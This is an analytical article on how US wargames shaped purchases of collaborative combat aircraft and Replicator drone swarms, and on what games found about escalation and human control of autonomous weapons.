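
### The 2024 exercise, when the missiles ran out

The institute followed up on 16–18 July 2024 with a tabletop exercise on supplies. More than 60 people took part, including staff from the Air Force's combat and transport commands and its research laboratory, according to the Mitchell Institute (2024). The head of Air Mobility Command, General Mike Minihan, helped open it. Winkler and Wilson each led one of the three teams.

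The teams again planned air operations around Taiwan, this time with eleven designs to choose from. At first they ignored supplies. Logistics specialists then worked out the fuel, weapons, people and transport needed for the first week, and the teams revised their plans.

*Logistics While Under Attack* (Gunzinger, 2025) describes in detail the supply problems that the wargame revealed in the teams' plans for armed drones. The original plans could have used up every air-to-air missile in the region in less than a week, and transport planes would have struggled to resupply the forward sites without being shot down. The teams often responded by proposing other types of drone. Two of the three replaced many of their armed flights with jammers and decoys, and all three suggested using uncrewed aircraft to carry supplies.

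The teams also asked for 45 per cent more expendable CCA than the institute had assumed would exist in 2030. The size of this shortage depends on the stock the institute chose. If it had assumed twice as many aircraft, there would have been enough to meet the same requests. Players who don't have to pay for aircraft also tend to ask for plenty. Gunzinger then recommended that the Air Force buy expendable CCA in the "high hundreds to low thousands", but added that someone still needed to work out how much effect each type would deliver for its cost.

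One team went beyond the list by modifying a design into a small circling weapon that would cost about 50,000 dollars, and it asked for 2,000 of them. The order would have cost 100 million dollars, about the price of ten of the aircraft Winkler's team had favoured a year earlier. This suggests that the players might have chosen quite differently if the institute had given them a budget and let them propose any design.

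### From the game to the production line

The Air Force was making the case for CCA before the July 2023 game. Its Scientific Advisory Board had studied the aircraft in 2022, and Gunzinger and colleagues took part of their definition of CCA from that study. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, announced a planning figure of 1,000 CCA, based on two for each of 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s. In April Air Force leaders told senators that the new fighter would be too expensive to buy in sufficient numbers, and that CCA would help make up the shortfall.

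When the institute published its report in February 2024, five companies already had contracts to design and build a fleet of at least a thousand aircraft. Defense One said the report echoed the Air Force's own argument. CSIS describes a massive increase in the programme's funding that spring, when the Air Force was aiming for thousands of aircraft. Officials would have drafted most of that budget before the report came out, although Air Force players may have brought ideas back from the game.

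The teams' requests for both periods of the game add up to 994, close to Kendall's 1,000. This is probably a coincidence, because the institute had limited what the teams could request, and an aircraft that survived the first two days could be counted twice.

The first designs do not closely follow the players' choices either. In 2024 the Air Force selected General Atomics and Anduril to develop the FQ-42A and the FQ-44A. Both aircraft use runways and can fly repeated missions, whereas the players' favourite for the first two days of the war was a throwaway drone without landing gear. The two selected aircraft are more like the mid-priced ones that the teams wanted later in the war. But Kendall had his own reason to prefer that price range, since he wanted each CCA to cost no more than a third as much as an F-35, or about $27 million.

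The Air Force's plans also shaped the institute's work. The institute's 2024 exercise included three designs that roughly matched what it knew about the Air Force's first batch, and the teams used more than 100 of them. Gunzinger then cited the usefulness of such designs as a reason to buy the existing ones quickly instead of waiting for something better. The players could hardly have reached a sharply different verdict on the first batch, because they were judging the institute's approximation of it, not the aircraft the companies were building.

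The clearest links between the games and the programme are personal contacts. Air Force staff played in the games, and Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, integration and wargaming, was the guest speaker when the institute launched its report on the 2024 exercise. David Deptula, a retired general and the institute's dean, said Air Force leaders had told him they valued the series. The evidence for the games' influence is therefore participants' testimony, much of it second-hand. Neither the institute's reports nor the press coverage of them identifies a requirement that the Air Force changed because of a game.

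In June 2026 the Air Force cleared its first CCA for production and awarded contracts to both General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). Anduril says its production line can deliver up to 150 aircraft a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. Its Ohio factory finished its first aircraft by the end of July. In October General Atomics took on Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, as a partner to help it meet the Air Force's surging demand over the next six years (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*).

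The software is less settled than the aircraft. Six other companies were still competing to develop the autonomy when the Air Force awarded the production contracts, according to *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026). The Air Force therefore started buying the aircraft while the question that the 2023 players had no means of answering was still open.

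### The case for improving a purchase already decided

The institute can reasonably reply that it never set out to test whether the Air Force should have CCA. The Air Force had already decided that, and the remaining risk was that it would buy the wrong ones. Deptula defends the series by saying that it brings "all the right people" together for difficult conversations about tradeoffs. A pilot may want more speed, an engineer can say how much it will cost, and a supply officer can point out that the missiles will run out within days. If the conversation stops the Air Force from spending 40 million dollars each on supersonic drones that its own planners would leave on the ground, the savings will be many times what the wargames cost.

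Gunzinger also acknowledges some of the limits, calling the exercises a start and asking the Air Force to follow them with computer models of whole campaigns and further studies of cost. This is the proper use of a small game, which can identify problems and ideas for others to measure.

The defence is weaker for the conclusions about quantity. Gunzinger and colleagues write that their wargames and related research "strongly support" the idea that collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) will help to fill the Air Force's gaps, and they urge the service to buy them at scale. But the games began with the purchase already decided, so they can't provide much support for buying CCA, or for buying more of them. A member of Congress who read only the summary might easily think that the players had chosen CCA after comparing them with the alternatives.

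Games can start from a wider question. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in June 2026, experts from the US Air Force, seven allied air forces and industry spent three days testing an imagined American air force of 2036 against several simultaneous crises, including a Russian attack on NATO. Players responsible for a whole air force can notice that they most need tankers, missiles or concrete shelters.

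## Did wargames about Taiwan lead to the purchase of drone swarms?

The public record does not show that wargames about Taiwan led the Pentagon to buy drone swarms. In a 2020 wargame, US Air Force planners saw masses of cheap drones help to defeat a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Three years later the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems, mainly with such a war in mind. But the two insiders who have written Replicator's history credit no wargame and attribute the programme to China's military growth, the needs of commanders in the Pacific, and the Pentagon's slowness in buying drones. Wargames may still have influenced the programme earlier, by shaping the operating concepts those commanders worked from.

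### Two defeats and a costly victory

Defense News (2021) reported that in a 2018 wargame, the Air Force fought a war in the South China Sea with much the same aircraft it then had, and lost in record time. The 2019 game simulated an invasion of Taiwan. The planners tried some aircraft that fought within range of Chinese weapons and others that attacked from a distance. They lost again, but thought they were closer to the right mix of aircraft.

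In the autumn of 2020 the Air Force played a two-week wargame and won, but only by confining the Chinese troops to one area of Taiwan, and with heavy loss of life. It used many drones, spread across hundreds of miles. Small, cheap ones above the Taiwan Strait shared data through a mesh network. Most only looked for targets, but some carried weapons that could hit small ships. Larger expendable drones flew from Guam to attack ships, aircraft and targets on land, and autonomous wingmen of the kind that became CCA flew beside the fighters. Lieutenant General Clint Hinote, who was in charge of the Air Force's strategy and requirements, pointed out that drones launched from Taiwan could be small and inexpensive. "You could buy hundreds of them," he said.

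The drones were one of several differences between defeat and victory. Blue also had a new stealth fighter, a better F-35, cargo planes that dropped pallets of missiles, and strengthened airfields across the Pacific. Taiwan had raised its defence spending. All the American services shared data through a network that did not yet exist. Any of these could have contributed much to the victory. To measure what the drones contributed, the Air Force would have had to replay the invasion without them, and Hinote did not mention such a replay.

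The officer playing China at first refused to invade, because he thought attacking such well-prepared forces would be irrational. The organisers made him go ahead so that the game could continue. Hinote saw his reluctance as a breakthrough, since the force was meant to deter a war. The refusal is encouraging, but it reflects one American officer's guess about what Chinese leaders would do.

The Air Force wanted the game to influence spending. It invited staff from the congressional defence committees to help shape the exercise and interpret the results, and it planned to take the findings to Congress. Hinote expected the game to influence a study of the future fighter fleet "to a great degree". This is better evidence than anyone has offered for *Ghost Fleet*, because Hinote ran requirements. But he was predicting an effect, and it was on fighters rather than small drones. Including congressional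 staff made a classified game more open than most, but it also meant that people who would advise on the budget had helped produce the evidence for it.

### RAND's thousand drones

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, studied the drone network with the Air Force office that ran the 2020 game. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* quotes a long explanation by David Ochmanek, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon official.

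Ochmanek asked his audience to imagine 1,000 drones over Taiwan and the Strait, flying ahead of the crewed fighters at just under the speed of sound. Each would look like an F-35 on Chinese radar. The Chinese could either use up their expensive missiles on the drones or let them find the invasion fleet. The fighters behind could attack using the drones' data without switching on their own radar, which would give away their position.

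When one drone detected a possible destroyer, others would gather to view it from several angles. Software would combine their sensor data, identify the ship and nominate it as a target. As a missile approached, the network would assign the missile to that ship and guide it to a particular point on the hull.

If nobody has to approve the choice of ship, the network and the missile together are an autonomous weapon system, because they select and engage the target. This is true even though most of these drones would carry no weapon and a budget official might classify them as reconnaissance. Ochmanek did not say at what point, if any, a person would confirm the attack.

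Ochmanek gave two reasons for making the drones autonomous. China would attack the satellites that remote pilots depend on, and nobody could remotely pilot hundreds or thousands of aircraft at once. The second reason applies even without jamming. Neither reason rules out having a person approve attacks. RAND examined eight classes of radio and concluded that drones no more than 10 kilometres apart could keep communicating through very heavy jamming. A network that robust might also be able to send a picture of a ship to a crewed fighter, so the crew could decide whether the drones should attack.

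The adjudicators in one Air Force game doubted what Ochmanek called "all the magic we were invoking". One asked who would command hundreds of drones. Ochmanek replied that it would be whoever commands 10,000 Uber drivers in Manhattan, by which he meant software. The comparison works for coordinating many vehicles but less well for war, where an enemy can jam the drones and disguise their targets. Still, the drones' value in the game depended on whether the adjudicators accepted his answer.

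### "The Thing"

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose) in the air, at sea and in other domains within 18 to 24 months. Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter, describe how Replicator began in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026).

In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, an adviser to Hicks, suggested that the Pentagon's leaders make a big bet on one type of equipment, to prove that the department could buy quickly. They called the plan "The Thing" and chose what to buy only afterwards. Hicks thought of uncrewed systems first, because she had watched the services resist them for years. The Navy, for example, had turned a planned carrier-based attack drone into a refuelling tanker. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war over Taiwan, had recently told Hicks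 and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs about the ways cheap autonomous systems could help. Hicks also visited the command during 2023 to watch troops experiment with new technology, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (2025).

The command already had an idea for using the drones, known as Hellscape. Its commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, told the Washington Post in June 2024 that he wanted to turn the Strait into "an unmanned hellscape". In the full quotation, reprinted by the Atlantic Council, he hoped to make the invaders miserable for a month and so gain time for the rest of the American forces to arrive. Trimble, in *Could A 'Moneyball Military' Deliver On Replicator’s Promises?*, attributed the concept to Paparo's predecessor, John Aquilino, though people often credit Paparo with the term. Trimble also connected the concept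 with the newly announced Replicator, so it is probably at least as old as that programme.

If wargames influenced Replicator, they most likely did so through joint operating concepts. Hicks and Sherman write that changes in these concepts were critical to Replicator's progress, and they single out the 2021 Joint Warfighting Concept as a common basis for planning. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said publicly that year that the chiefs had rethought the concept because Blue had done so badly in an October 2020 wargame. These statements link the game to Replicator indirectly, but neither Hyten nor Hicks and Sherman said that the game had shown a need for drone swarms. Indo-Pacific Command may also have drawn on its own games in its request to Hicks, but that request is not public.

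The name did come from fiction. Shanaberger remembered a machine in the film *The Prestige* that duplicates top hats, which made Sherman think of the replicators in *Star Trek*. By then the team had already settled on cheap autonomous systems. Without Hicks and Sherman's written account, people might wrongly credit *Star Trek* with inspiring the billion-dollar weapons programme.

### What the first billion dollars bought

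Replicator cost about 1 billion dollars over two years, or roughly 0.05 per cent of the defence budget each year. The Pentagon asked Congress for permission to move 300 million dollars from other programmes, received 200 million in the 2024 budget and requested 500 million for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

The Pentagon kept most of its choices secret. The systems it has confirmed include the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition that can circle before it attacks; the Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones from Anduril; and the C-100, a small drone from Performance Drone Works. It reportedly also chose Anduril's Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle. These systems are quite unlike RAND's fast decoys. Small battlefield drones also have trouble covering the distances in the Pacific, and the Congressional Research Service lists range among the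 questions for Congress. If the Taiwan games had determined the Pentagon's choices, one would expect more long-range aircraft, though some may be among the secret purchases.

Despite the programme's title, not everything in it is an autonomous weapon. An operator normally picks the Switchblade's target on a screen, and the Ghost-X is mainly a scout. The software may matter more in the long run. The Pentagon hired seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for commanding many drones together, and an official expected the second round of purchases to focus on letting drones collaborate "to create lethal effects". If such software let drones attack targets without an operator's approval, an update could turn remotely operated weapons that the Pentagon had already bought into autonomous ones.

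The first deliveries came in May 2024. The Pentagon was supposed to have fielded thousands of drones by the summer of 2025, but a former official said it had fielded only hundreds. Hicks and Sherman point out that the same official said thousands more were on contract and still being produced. They say the programme was on schedule when they left office in January 2025, but that they don't know whether it met its deadline. William Greenwalt, the former official who had helped to document the delays in JCIDS, had warned Congress in October 2023 that the acquisition system was "simply not capable" of such speed except in very limited circumstances. Judging by the delivery figures, he was largely right. Congress made the schedule harder to meet by passing the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passing a regular one for 2025.

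### The successor and its 54.6 billion dollars

In 2025 the Pentagon transferred Replicator's work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. Replicator's second part, which bought defences against small drones, went to a separate task force.

The new group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Part of the increase comes from counting existing work in a single request. An official told Task & Purpose that the request combined $53.6 billion for all the department's uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance, so it covers work that other offices had previously paid for. The Pentagon also wanted most of the money to come from a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure outside the normal defence appropriation,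 which Breaking Defense (2026) called a bet. The request for uncrewed systems was still very large, and it came before Hegseth appointed a single manager for them in July and proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command.

When Paparo announced in December 2025 that Replicator was "alive", he was referring to live exercises with the equipment and simulations of how it could help in a war, Breaking Defense reported. These wargames came after the purchase and helped commanders work out how to use what the Pentagon had bought.

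### How much autonomy a war over Taiwan needs

*Swarms over the Strait* (2024), the best-known public study of drones in a war over Taiwan, came out ten months after Hicks announced Replicator, so it cannot have caused the programme. Stacie Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They compiled data on international drone transfers since 1995, studied recent wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and ran a tabletop exercise on Taiwan. O'Donnell (2024), in *How Underwater Drones Could Shape a Potential Taiwan-China Conflict*, called the exercise a "war-gaming experiment". Its stated aim was to develop new ways of using drones. This was a sensible way to collect ideas, but participants given that task were unlikely to recommend other weapons, such as artillery, instead.

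Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell found that drones had improved existing ways of fighting without transforming them, and that drones alone would not win a war over Taiwan. They thought China was currently better placed to use drones because it had more of them and was much closer to Taiwan. An American drone would have to fly more than 1,700 miles from Guam, or about 400 from the northern Philippines. The United States therefore needed longer-range drones, which would cost more than Ukraine's, so it would have fewer of them.

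They expected most American drones to remain remotely piloted or only partly autonomous, and urged the Pentagon to train many more pilots. The main exception was a drone that crashes into ships. They recommended buying large numbers of these with "relatively simple autonomy" to overwhelm the Chinese fleet's defences. At a panel covered in The Maritime Executive's *Study*, Pettyjohn said that such a drone would not need to contact its base. It could identify a ship by its signature and attack it on its own, which makes it an autonomous weapon system.

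*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from the Belfer Center, goes further and calls fully autonomous weapons "necessary" to the American defence of the island because jamming would make communication impossible. RAND's radio study casts some doubt on that, at least for drones flying close together.

Attacks on warships in open water are about the easiest case for autonomy, since there are few bystanders and a destroyer is hard to mistake for anything else. The Strait would be harder because, as Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) note in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, China plans to add requisitioned civilian ships to its invasion fleet. A drone that recognises only warships would let those ships and their troops through, but one that also attacks ferries and cargo ships might sink a ship that has no part in the war. The recommendations in *Swarms over the Strait* cover range, numbers, training,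 exports and industry, but they do not address this problem or propose any conditions on when the ship-hunting drones may choose a target.

By 2026 Pettyjohn and Campbell had come to think that Hellscape suited Taiwan better than the United States, because drones launched from the island can be small and cheap. They divide the approaches to the coast into four layers. Long-range air, surface and underwater drones attack the invading fleet from 80 to 40 kilometres out and make it use up its defensive missiles. From 40 to 5 kilometres, mines slow the landing craft and one-way attack drones hit them. Short-range drones cover the last 5 kilometres and the beaches. Pettyjohn and Campbell present this as a starting point for Taiwan to test and refine. The plan still requires a great many drones, but their analysis gives the Pentagon a reason not to assume that Ukraine's drone tactics would work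 for US forces operating from Guam.

### Ukraine, China and the drone companies

Defence officials have said that Replicator drew on the war in Ukraine, where by some estimates the defenders were using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month. The timing supports this. The Air Force had its wargame victory with drones in 2020, but the Pentagon did not start a mass purchase until 2023, after Ukraine had shown that a real army could obtain cheap drones in large numbers and use them under fire. Two months before Replicator, *Can Cheap Drones Be the Answer to Tensions in the Taiwan Strait?* (2023), a commentary from Ochmanek's organisation, RAND, began with the lessons of Ukraine.

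The idea of using drone swarms in a conflict over Taiwan didn't come from the war in Ukraine, however, since the Air Force and RAND were working on it before Russia's full-scale invasion. It seems reasonable to infer that the games made the idea familiar to planners and the war made it credible to the people who control funding. That fits the dates, but no official has described it that way.

China's build-up is the reason officials gave most consistently. Hicks said Replicator would help overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The build-up also underlies the other explanations, because China is why the Air Force chose Taiwan as its scenario and why Indo-Pacific Command asked for drones. American work on drones also influences China. Chinese military researchers closely follow American drone technology and search US defence publications for weaknesses, according to CNA's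 *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), and Chinese state television broadcast a half-hour programme on Replicator in 2024. American planners now have to include Chinese swarms in their games, which gives them another reason to ask for more drones.

Industry had wanted something like Replicator for years. Christian Brose, then the president of Anduril, scolded other executives for anonymously attacking a programme that did what many in defence technology had called for. Anduril makes three of the publicly named systems, so Brose had a commercial reason to defend the programme. But the announcement surprised the industry. One venture capitalist compared it to a "sucker punch", and some executives complained for months that they could not find out what the Pentagon wanted. This suggests that companies helped create the general demand but did not design the programme. Hicks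 wanted to create an American drone industry because a Chinese company, DJI, dominated the market for small drones. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show Air Force Isn’t Accelerating Fast Enough, Hinote Says*, Hinote had similarly argued that the Air Force would need small new companies to build enough uncrewed aircraft.

### The Marine Corps and its closed games

The Marine Corps was much more willing to say that wargames had changed its forces. In March 2020 its commandant, General David Berger, published *Force Design 2030*, a plan to prepare the Corps for a war with China among the islands of the western Pacific. He proposed to get rid of all seven tank companies and cut the cannon artillery from 21 batteries to 5. In return the Corps would gain 14 rocket batteries and go from three drone squadrons to six. Berger cited wargames as part of the basis for these changes, and the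 Corps gave up its tanks soon afterwards.

This is far stronger evidence of wargames' influence than any for Replicator, because an official document cites the games and the Marine Corps then changed its force. But it is weak evidence of demand for autonomous weapons, because the large drone the Corps went on to buy, the MQ-9 Reaper, is remotely piloted.

In 2022 a group of retired generals and other former officers began to campaign publicly against the plan. They complained that the Corps had kept the games closed, so nobody outside could check the results, and had shaped them to fit a force that Berger already wanted. A game about small units hiding on islands and firing missiles at ships will make tanks look useless, even though the same Marines might badly need them in Korea or the Middle East.

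The Corps replied that no single game had decided the design, that it had also used other analysis and experiments, and that it would keep testing and correcting the plan. It could not publish everything, because the games dealt with the weaknesses of American forces in a war with China. Berger's supporters added that the national defence strategy had told the services to concentrate on China, so it was reasonable to choose China as the enemy. At a Brookings event (2025) with Berger on the panel, the moderator still called the changes controversial and said they had pushed hard on innovation, including robotics.

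The retired officers were right that outsiders could not check the games, but they did not prove that anyone had rigged the results. Before Berger became commandant, he ran the command that develops the Corps' future forces, so he may have learned from its games or steered them. The Corps could have tested the accusation without publishing secrets by letting a few critics who still held security clearances replay the games with the tanks put back and a different enemy.

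## What do wargames find when they test escalation and human control?

A few wargames have focused on the dangers of autonomous weapons instead of the best mix to buy. In the most alarming one, run by RAND, machines made many of the decisions in a crisis that ended in missile attacks on two fleets. In a more reassuring set, American military personnel refused to start a war over a lost drone. These results can both be right, because people who care less about losing a machine may also take more risks with it. The games are small, and, as far as the public record shows, no requirement, doctrine or UN negotiating text cites any of them.

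### A blockade of one port

Escalation means that a conflict becomes more violent or spreads. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the consequences look too severe. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND studied both in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Their wargame was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all sides had autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the question behind the game was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at that speed.

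On one side, Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and put uncrewed equipment in danger. China, on the other side, left many decisions to AI, but it had more people aboard the vessels that carried out those decisions because its forces were less modern.

Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI that advised Chinese commanders, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy for the exercise, and China only watched.

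Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade a Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China moved on to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died yet, but the allies decided that China had gone too far and sank a submarine with its crew aboard. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalled. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew out of range. China then declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

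RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the players' moves support another explanation at least as well. The Chinese side probably saw an empty cargo ship and a few uncrewed aircraft as safe targets because destroying them would kill no one. People on the allied side, apparently with time to think, then decided to respond to the attacks as a whole with one that killed a crew.

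According to the foundation's account, RAND considers escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines take the risks, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people take the risks. But the allies, who had chosen the safer arrangement, spent much of the game reacting, while China determined when the conflict would escalate. A cautious reader could conclude that a person should approve attacks, but one who wants weapons to have more autonomy could point out that the side with faster machines won.

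RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. Wong and colleagues also ran no comparison game with ordinary crewed forces, which matters because players escalate in unexpected ways without AI too. In a 2014 simulation of amphibious warfare between China and the US–Japanese alliance, each side misjudged how the other would respond. Laoshi did not exist, so somebody had to invent its behaviour. If they had imagined an AI that could explain its blockade, the Americans might have been less confused.

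### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) supplied the missing comparison by running the same crisis seven times and changing one detail. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over neighbouring Dakastan, a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that the four people aboard had died.

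All 28 players had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, assigned them at random to teams of three to five. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander, while a note-taker recorded the discussion.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and two of them also sent forces across the border to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended a strike. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force nearby. One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator," and several players joked about the loss. An Army colonel on one of the other teams said the gloves were off.

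Seven games are too few for ordinary statistics, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but the split would be unlikely if the type of aircraft made no difference. If three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes regardless, the probability that all three would end up in the crewed group by chance is 1 in 35.

A survey of 158 American military officers addressed another weakness of the games, which had not separated the effect of having a crew aboard the aircraft from the effect of the crew's deaths. In the survey, Lin-Greenberg also told some officers that the enemy had captured the pilot, and others that the pilot had been rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses for the drone than for the crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

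Real governments have behaved similarly. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because a Predator is remotely piloted and this one was unarmed. They show how people react to losing a machine. If an autonomous drone had killed Katunian soldiers by mistake, Katunia would have had deaths to avenge, and the Americans' calm about their own equipment would have done little to prevent escalation. The players were also military staff planning for a commander, and a president facing an angry public might choose differently.

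### Why calmer reactions can make risky missions more common

A government that expects little trouble from losing a drone has less reason to avoid deploying it. In a Stanford talk on *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make clashes between states more frequent but less intense. Whether this is safer overall depends on how much more frequent the clashes become.

Suppose an air force flies ten crewed missions a year along a hostile coast and loses one aircraft. Each loss has a 50 per cent chance of leading to air strikes. The air force then switches to drones, flies 100 missions a year and loses ten. Each loss now has only a 10 per cent chance of leading to strikes, but because there are ten times as many losses, the air force can expect strikes about once a year instead of once every two years.

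In a further wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down drones when they do not expect retaliation. Breaking Defense reported that Russian pilots have harassed American MQ-9s over Syria and forced one to crash into the Black Sea. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones to spare. This would explain much of what happened in RAND's game, where both sides tolerated attacks on machines until the allies no longer would.

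Uncrewed systems could calm a crisis in some ways. Nobody has to rescue a captured drone, and a government can deny losing one. Drones that watch a border for days can reveal preparations for an attack, which makes surprise attacks harder and false alarms less likely. None of these advantages requires a drone to choose its own targets. Letting it do so brings most of the added danger, because it may misread a signal that a person would have understood, or fire before anyone can intervene.

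Some kinds of autonomy are probably safer than others. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account treats automatic missile defences as less worrying than equally fast attacking systems, because the defences act only when something is coming towards them. They can still mistake an airliner for a threat. Slower weapons, such as drones that circle before attacking, leave time for a person to approve the target if the radio link is still working.

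### Accuracy, training and the rules for firing

In a larger game at Stanford, players had to say how much freedom they would give an AI weapon. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds and put them into 48 teams. In the scenario, small Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan, and each team had to advise the president on when to fire. Teams could recommend letting the AI weapon fire automatically, using it only to find targets, or leaving it switched off.

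The organisers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither had a detectable effect on the teams' advice, though with roughly 24 teams on each side of each comparison, the study could have missed a modest effect. If the finding holds, people who specify accuracy in figures when they write requirements, as the imaginary navy did, cannot rely on commanders to give a less accurate weapon less freedom.

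In the second half of the game, the president used the weapon in fully automatic mode regardless of the team's advice, and it killed Chinese militia members by mistake. Teams then responded differently depending on whether China was trying to escalate or to keep things as they were. Because the organisers scripted the accident, the game can show how people respond to such an accident but not how likely one is. Lamparth and colleagues had language models play the same game for comparison.

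The Hoover Institution, the Stanford think tank whose staff helped design that game, ran one on a similar theme in the autumn of 2025. Keating (2026), who played a Chinese military leader, described it in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The players had an AI system that could choose a response to an American attack faster than any human, but nobody had used it in combat, and it had reached only 95 per cent accuracy in tests. After a tense discussion, they switched it on but required a person to give the final order before it fired, which by Keating's account was still not cautious enough.

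Human approval is a weaker safeguard when it has to come quickly. Keating's team wanted the system because it might save seconds, but an operator who has only seconds to approve an attack has little chance of discovering that the machine is wrong. To address this problem, a requirement that an operator approve each attack would also have to specify how much time the operator gets and what information the screen must show.

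The main evidence against the alarming view comes from *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security took part in two tabletop exercises for the study. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. Only one group knew how much AI Purple State used. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Most players combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other measures. CSIS concluded that AI does not create risks on its own, and that people would still look for ways to slow a crisis down.

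CSIS rightly complained that claims about AI and escalation, including RAND's, had rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also objects that many pessimistic arguments depend on strong negative assumptions about uncertainty. But the CSIS exercise could hardly have produced the danger that worried RAND. The organisers had fixed all of Purple's moves in advance, so no machine could surprise anyone, and the players had time to talk. The exercise also compared only 29 people, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The result is good evidence that experienced officials do not panic when they hear that a rival has AI, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if two autonomous fleets met at sea.

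### Four kinds of control

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studied the narrower question of which parts of an attack a person should control. Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021), in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, report on six regional exercises held between September 2020 and June 2021. The 198 participants were specialists in technology, military operations or law, and came from 75 countries, including Russia, India, Jordan, Lebanon and most of western Europe. Governments nominated some of them, and UNIDIR invited others as independent experts.

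Participants could choose among four levels of control for each step of an attack:

- Under full direct control, the operator does everything.
- With a human "in the loop", the machine does the task but needs a person's approval for specific actions.
- With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can correct or abort what it does.
- With a human "off the loop", nobody supervises or intervenes.

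A weapon that selects and attacks targets counts as an autonomous weapon system whether a person is "out of the loop" or "on the loop" and able to abort the attack.

The organisers set all four scenarios on land, in a war between two states. They varied whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were inside it, whether its location was known, and how much danger there was to civilians and their buildings. The experts' preferences changed from one step to the next:

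| Step | Where the experts leaned |
|---|---|
| Find, fix and track the target | Most open to autonomy. Technical and military experts leaned towards a person on or off the loop. Lawyers wanted a person in the loop when civilians faced more risk. |
| Make the final legal and risk checks | When civilians faced more risk, lawyers leaned towards full direct control, while the other experts would also consider a person in the loop. |
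| Attack | The strictest control in most scenarios. With a known location and little or no risk to civilians, views were spread almost equally over all four options. |
| Assess the result | The widest range of views. Military experts accepted more autonomy than technical experts and lawyers. |

Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded that a system that carries out every step without human control or supervision is not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. Few participants chose full autonomy throughout, which supports that conclusion, but few chose full direct control throughout either. The even split over attacks on a known target away from civilians also shows that many of these experts would accept some autonomous weapons. UNIDIR used the scores to start discussions, not as statistics, so the scores can't establish how many would.

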